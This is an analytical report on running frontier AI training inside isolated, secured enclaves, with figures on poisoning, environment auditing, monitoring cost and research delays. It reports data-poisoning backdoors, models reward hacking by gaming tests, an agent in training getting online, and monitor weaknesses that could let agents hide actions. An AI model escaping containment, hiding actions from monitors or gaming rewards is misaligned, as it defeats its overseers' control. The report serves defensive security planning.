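The SL5 draft treats all outside data as a possible attack. Thiergart and colleagues require the staging area to be physically separate from internal systems. Automatic screening covers text, code, images and audio, and they suggest stricter thresholds for training data. Data that fails screening goes into quarantine. If people review only a sample of it, the sample has to be large enough to show whether the detector works. The developer keeps examples of the attacks it finds. It also records which version of the detector screened each item, so it can rescan old data when detection improves.

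Thiergart and colleagues concede that sophisticated attackers can get past today's detectors, and they list whether anyone can build a reliable one as an open question. Human review adds little protection because the detailed rules require people to check only what the detector flags or can't process. A poisoned document that the detector misses may therefore go into training unread.

A developer could also have people read a sample of the accepted data, but the sample could miss a successful attack, which may need very few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing a backdoor that made them write gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models saw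 over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In fine-tuning, too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

If a developer imported 200 million web pages as training text and 250 were poisoned, reviewers would have to read about 2.4 million pages for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. At 10 kilobytes a page, reading them would take roughly 270,000 hours.

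An attacker first has to get the documents into the collection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would work for comments posted on public web pages. They simulated the attack on saved pages, so no real site was affected:

- 3.4 per cent of pages had comments;
- 72 per cent of the planted comments survived when a program extracted the page's text;
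- 5.5 per cent of those then passed the usual filters for training data.

Multiplying these gives a 0.13 per cent chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds. That is low, but automated software can post comments on a great many pages. The filters remove poor writing, but a well-written false claim can pass them.

The effect of poisoned text on the finished model is less clear. Graf and colleagues planted opinions that favoured one company over another, and found that later fine-tuning on clean data weakened the effect. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of it, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a different attack, in which a backdoor makes an agent take a harmful action, becomes more successful as model size increases. A developer therefore can't rely on a large model or later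 clean training to solve the problem.

Rewriting imported text with a trusted model before training may help. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed the signal from odd strings such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived.

### Environments have to be run

A program can check a label because only a few values are valid. An environment consists of one or more programs that have to be able to run tests, change files and calculate scores. A format check can show that the required files are present, but not whether the scoring program rewards the right behaviour. The developer can learn that only by running the environment and seeing which attempts score well.

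Many environments are faulty even when nobody is attacking them. Some reject correct work, which wastes training, and some accept incorrect work, which is worse because the model learns to repeat it.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five software engineers then reviewed each flagged task. Weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, were the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the figure at 4.1 per cent, so a developer that relied mainly on agents might miss many of these faults.

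OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an earlier audit that found serious problems in 59.4 per cent of 138 tasks. All 138 were tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

Weak tests matter more when a model looks for ways around them. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three frontier models to pass 1,860 tasks without doing the work. The models succeeded on 409 of them, or 22 per cent, without seeing the scoring programs' code.

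The rate also depends on how capable the cheating model is. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had models write code changes that passed a task's tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22 per cent of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 58 per cent. This is a particular problem for an enclave, because a vendor or staging team would normally test environments with a weaker model than the protected one, and may miss a shortcut that only the protected model finds.

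Rajan also checked data that had already been used for training. AI reviewers judged that 6.9 per cent of 873 attempts counted as successful in an open coding agent's training set were wrong fixes, though no person checked those judgments. In one case, the code removed security checks from a service that issues login tokens, and the tests still passed. As far as anyone knows, these faults were accidents, but a saboteur could introduce a similar weakness on purpose, and a reviewer would have trouble telling it from an ordinary mistake.

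The best available check is to run the environment on solutions whose correct scores are known. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) proposes supplying every task with two honest solutions and several cheats, and releasing the task only if its scoring program gives the honest solutions full marks and the cheats nothing. Having two honest solutions helps expose a scoring program that accepts only one way of doing the task. A developer could require such sets from its vendors, rerun them in a sandbox in the staging area and add cheats of its own that the vendors haven't seen. An environment that passes may still be vulnerable to cheats that nobody thought to include.

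AI models can suggest more cheats and write stronger tests, but their work needs checking too. In Rajan's experiments, 62 per cent of the repair tests that a model wrote failed on the correct solution. A program removed those tests, and an AI judge then assessed whether the remaining ones blocked cheats. Among the cases where the judge said a test blocked a cheat and running the code could check this, the judge was wrong 38 per cent of the time. Rajan recommends running the code to check whether a test blocks a cheat wherever possible.

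People can repair environments faster than you might expect from these numbers. Rajan cites a project that repaired or retired 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks in 404 engineer-hours, about 33 minutes for each task in the benchmark. At that pace, 50,000 tasks would take about 28,000 hours, or a year's work for about 14 people. A large developer could afford that, but it would also have to check new deliveries.

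The developer also has to keep checking after training starts, because the model may discover new shortcuts as it improves. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading each code change in a separate environment, so that the model can't tamper with the grader by altering its own sandbox. If a change passed the tests, an AI judge looked for signs of cheating, and changes that had passed by cheating earned no reward. Beam's developer also looked for nearly identical solutions that had received different scores. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes cleaning and screening the environments before training, then auditing throughout it.

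In an enclave, these audits can run next to the trainer and send out only a list of suspicious task numbers. Staff can then withdraw those tasks and examine them in the surrounding network. If the import log also records which tasks each version of the model trained on, the developer can go back to weights saved before the model trained on the faulty task.

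## What the restrictions cost in research speed

Reviews, stored copies and locked rooms all hinder research, but in different ways, so a developer that combines their effects into one figure can't tell which to reduce.

| Cost | Example | When the developer pays it |
|---|---|---|
| One-off engineering | Rebuilding thousands of environments to run offline | Once, and again after a major redesign |
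| Added delay per round | Reviewing answers before raters see them | In every round |
| Extra computing | Running one model to monitor another | For as long as the model runs |
| Lost realism | Training on stored pages instead of the live web | When the model meets the real thing |
| Fewer people | An expert without clearance can't examine a failed run | Whenever something unusual happens |

Delays continue for as long as the developer trains models, whereas the engineering work eventually ends, though it may cost the most money. Losing realism sometimes does little harm, as with the search agent trained on a local copy of Wikipedia.

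Having fewer people with clearance can delay repairs, which is easy to overlook until something breaks. Suppose ten people understand a component that fails overnight, and each is available a third of the time, independently of the others. The chance that none of them is available is about 2 per cent. If only two of the ten have clearance, the chance that neither is available is 44 per cent. A developer can arrange for someone to be on call, but two people can't share that duty for long.

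### A round of human feedback

For a loop that runs in batches, the time for one round is:

round time = generation + release review + rating + inbound screening + training

The table gives illustrative figures, in days, for a developer that rates outputs outside the enclave and for one that uses an AI judge inside it.

| Stage | Outside raters, no enclave | Outside raters, with enclave | AI judge inside |
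|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Release review | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rating | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Inbound screening | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Training | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Rounds in 70 days | 10 | 7 | 20 |

With the enclave, ten rounds take 100 days instead of 70. Most of the extra time is spent on release review, and its length depends on how many reviewers the developer employs. Reading the sample of 2,400 outputs described earlier takes 120 hours, so ten people reading six hours a day would finish in two days. Four people would need five days, which would lengthen each round to 13 days, and only five rounds would fit into 70 days.

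The day for inbound screening includes time to compare the labels with an AI judge's and to investigate raters whose answers look odd. Screening could take much less than a day if a program only had to check the labels' format.

The developer can also keep the old pace by overlapping the rounds, starting a new batch every seven days without waiting for the last one to finish. The reviewers then read one batch while the raters work on another. But training on each batch finishes three days after the next batch starts, so the raters always judge a model that hasn't yet been trained on the previous batch.

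The AI judge makes the loop twice as fast as it was before the enclave. Twenty rounds of AI feedback may still teach the model less than seven rounds of human feedback, given the plateau Banerjee and colleagues found. Faster rounds are most useful for preferences the judge already handles well.

### Delays inside an agent's rollout

If an agent makes 50 tool calls in a rollout, a delay of a tenth of a second per call adds only 5 seconds, but a one-minute review of each call adds 50 minutes. With these reviews, the eight-minute coding rollout from the earlier example would take 58 minutes.

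The effect on the whole run depends on how the developer organises it. In synchronous training, the trainer waits for every rollout in a batch before it updates the weights. A 10-minute step would take 60 minutes, and a run of 1,000 steps would take six weeks instead of one.

In asynchronous training, the inference servers start new rollouts while others are waiting, and the trainer updates the weights whenever enough rollouts have finished. The AI chips stay busy, but more rollouts have to be open at once:

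rollouts in progress = rollouts finished per minute × minutes per rollout

To finish 8,192 rollouts every ten minutes, the developer needs about 6,600 in progress at once if each takes eight minutes, and about 47,500 if each takes 58. With two processor cores per sandbox, the longer rollouts require roughly 500 large servers instead of 70, and most of them are idle while a check runs. The inference servers also have to store or recompute everything each waiting agent has read.

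The longer rollouts also span more weight updates. At one update every ten minutes, the weights change almost six times during a 58-minute rollout. The developer avoids the wait by training on older data.

Even rare checks can slow a synchronous run. Suppose a fast filter passes 99 per cent of actions and sends the rest to a slower AI check that takes a minute. The average rollout loses only 30 seconds, but in a batch of 8,192, at least one rollout will usually have five flagged actions, and the trainer has to wait for it. This could lengthen the step by up to five minutes, or 50 per cent. The developer can avoid this delay by leaving the slowest few rollouts for the next batch.

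### When older data stops helping

Old data records what an earlier version of the model did. Suppose a coding agent used to fail to run the tests, and a few updates fixed that. Training on more examples of that mistake no longer helps. If the agent has since started editing the tests so that they pass, the old rollouts contain no examples of this, so training on them can't discourage it.

Delay does the most harm when the model is changing quickly, and when it has just started getting high scores without doing the work. It does less harm late in a run, when each update changes the model little, and when the feedback is about stable preferences, such as a liking for clear prose.

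Reinforcement learning can partly correct for old data by weighting each token:

weight = probability under the current version / probability under the version that wrote it

If the old version chose a token with 20 per cent probability and the current one would choose it with 30 per cent, the weight is 1.5. Small differences multiply across tokens. If every token in a 200-token command is 1 per cent more likely under the current version, the whole command is about seven times as likely. Over the 10,000 tokens of a rollout, the same difference gives a ratio of more than 10^43. In practice the changes go in both directions and partly cancel out, but training methods still usually weight tokens separately and limit how far any weight can move from 1. The limit keeps training stable but leaves the correction incomplete.

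How preference labels go out of date depends on how the developer uses them. If the developer trains a reward model on them, the language model still writes fresh answers inside the enclave, so only the reward model is out of date. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the old answers themselves. A developer that expects long delays therefore has a reason to keep the reward model, even though direct preference optimization is simpler.

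Old or borrowed answers can be useful, as Banerjee and colleagues showed, though Meta still collected new labels every week for Llama 2. Neither project reports the effect of waiting an extra three days, which will depend on the model, the task and the training method.

Before building an enclave, a developer can measure how delays to rollouts and preference labels would affect training. It could train a released model several times on the same tasks, with rollouts delayed by 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 updates in each run, and compare the final scores. It could then repeat the test with preference labels delayed by one to four weeks. The developer should use its own training software. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*, which describes an openly released model trained with reinforcement learning, acknowledges that open-source training tools still have notable shortcomings compared with those inside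 frontier developers.

A comparison of asynchronous and synchronous training has to include speed. Suppose using rollouts that are six updates old makes each step 10 per cent less useful but cuts the time per step from 60 minutes to 10, because the trainer no longer has to wait. In an hour, the asynchronous run makes 5.4 steps' worth of progress and the synchronous run makes one. Even a 50 per cent loss per step would be worth accepting, unless the run became unstable and had to go back to an earlier version of the weights.

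Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging updates between enclaves once a day. This is a much harder test, because the sites' models could drift far apart between exchanges.

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

Two frontier developers have reported how tighter controls affected their research. Neither was building a capped weight enclave, so their experience is only a partial guide.

In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) calls this the first time the company had paused development over safety concerns.

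The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer because it first wanted evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked and the model behaved well. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Forlini reports an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the break-in, which excludes the lost research time.

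OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training got online through a misconfigured DNS server on the 20th. Constantin reports that the company stopped its top training work for 11 days and moved it to a stored copy of the web. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, though it is unclear whether that included the largest run.

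The two pauses total 25 days, though they may not have stopped the same work. Routine delays can take up about as much time without anyone announcing a pause. In the illustrative feedback loop, three extra days per round add up to 24 days after eight rounds.

OpenAI also estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors, with large differences between workloads. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

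Monitoring's 20 per cent overhead applies only to the computing used to write rollouts. If writing rollouts takes 80 per cent of a run's computing, monitoring adds 16 per cent to the total. On the same hardware, a seven-day run would take about eight days.

The money doesn't guarantee complete monitoring. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Reuters reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

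### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and, during that time, built a classifier that recognises attempts to escape or probe the test environment. In evaluations, the classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In training, a model might learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to make such attempts, so Anthropic modified the classifier to reduce that incentive.

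By 31 August the company had resumed most of its reinforcement learning. Some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review, and others pending an updated classifier. Outside cybersecurity tests had also restarted under new rules. The company tightened its own tests again on 9 October by cutting live internet access from all internal evaluations, Constantin reports.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic blocks most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, while Anthropic says it blocks all outbound traffic by default. The two descriptions may refer to the same arrangement, since a default can have exceptions.

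The block came out of a security effort that began in April and was mostly finished before the July incidents. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also moved temporarily from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. If all 150 engineers had spent ten weeks on the effort, their work would have totaled about 30 person-years.

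Anthropic also froze changes to its production training environments for about a month in April, because it was producing environments faster than it could check them and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and put them back only after fixing them.

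Skipping such checks also slows research. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started reward hacking.

### How much of the cost comes from isolation

Network isolation accounts for only part of this lost time. The developers were also checking whether their models behaved well, which they would have needed to do even without an enclave.

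| Measure | Main purpose | Needed for isolation? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Securing research environments and extending monitoring | Partly |
| OpenAI's largest run held back | Gathering evidence about safeguards and the model's behaviour | Mostly not |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause | Containing a model that had got online | Yes |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Detecting harmful actions | No |
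| Anthropic's pause of several weeks | Adding live monitoring to training | Mostly not |
| Anthropic's April freeze | Repairing faulty environments | No |
| Anthropic's outbound block | Closing routes out of its clusters | Yes |

OpenAI told reporters that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also concluded that its unreleased Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the two companies' announcements, notes that neither fully stopped training and judges that Anthropic's pause in reinforcement learning was plausibly much more expensive than its pause in cybersecurity tests.

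These figures could lead a planner to overestimate or underestimate the burden of the restrictions. Both companies changed systems already in use, sometimes in a hurry after an incident, which usually takes more effort than designing for isolation from the start. But they didn't have to vet hundreds of raters, limit outgoing traffic to half a megabit per second or disconnect their offices from the internet. No one yet knows how much those measures would slow research at a frontier developer.

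### Whether isolated development is workable

Some security specialists think no frontier developer will ever accept the isolation SL5 requires. One of them, who used to work on formal security standards, recalls telling clients that only one measure would give them the protection they wanted. The clients would refuse it, install something weaker and treat it as equivalent. The same specialist doubts that even RAND's full list of measures would protect weights in daily use from a top-priority state operation for two years. If that doubt is right, a developer might slow its research and still lose the weights.

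A software developer who spent about six years working on an air-gapped network agrees that it is annoying but says it is doable. Many of the annoyances can be fixed if someone has time to work out how. For example, a company that starts early can allow working from home for now while it tries out a second secure office closer to where people live. If it waits for an emergency, it will simply ban working from home.

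AI has made air gaps a bigger disadvantage, because programmers increasingly rely on outside coding tools that wouldn't work inside one. A frontier developer is better placed than most companies, since it can run its own models on the secured network. It would still need a contract, an installation and spare computing capacity for every other product its staff depend on.

The events of 2026 count against the strongest form of the sceptics' claim. OpenAI took its frontier training off the live internet and accepted weeks of delay while competing hard with Anthropic. However, the sceptics also predicted that companies would choose weaker substitutes, and Anthropic's default block on outbound traffic is weaker than an air gap. OpenAI says its offline rule will last until better safeguards exist, and Constantin reports that full isolation isn't yet possible because tests still need some outside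 connections to run and be monitored.

A company can accept a ten-day round much more easily if its rivals have ten-day rounds too. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours.

The SL5 Task Force proposes to address the problem of speed by preparing the slow measures, such as buildings and chips, early enough that the rest takes only six months. If construction takes three years, a developer that starts when its model becomes sensitive must either train it without the protection for those three years or stop training. A developer that has already built the facility faces six months of disruption, and its researchers can work much as before until that disruption begins.

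*Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short post addressed to a company's head of security, proposes smaller projects on the same principle. A developer could lay extra network cables and leave them unused. It could record which websites its employees visit, with their consent, and find a replacement for each, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. It could also offer engineers a more secure way to access the weights, let them switch back when they complain, and keep improving the new method until they no longer mind using it.

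The same approach would work for post-training. A developer could have one team train an already released model for a month using only stored packages, stored web pages and batched ratings. The team would record each failed request and each hour spent waiting, and the developer could use that record to decide which delays to fix first. No secrets would be at risk, so the team could reconnect whenever the work stopped.
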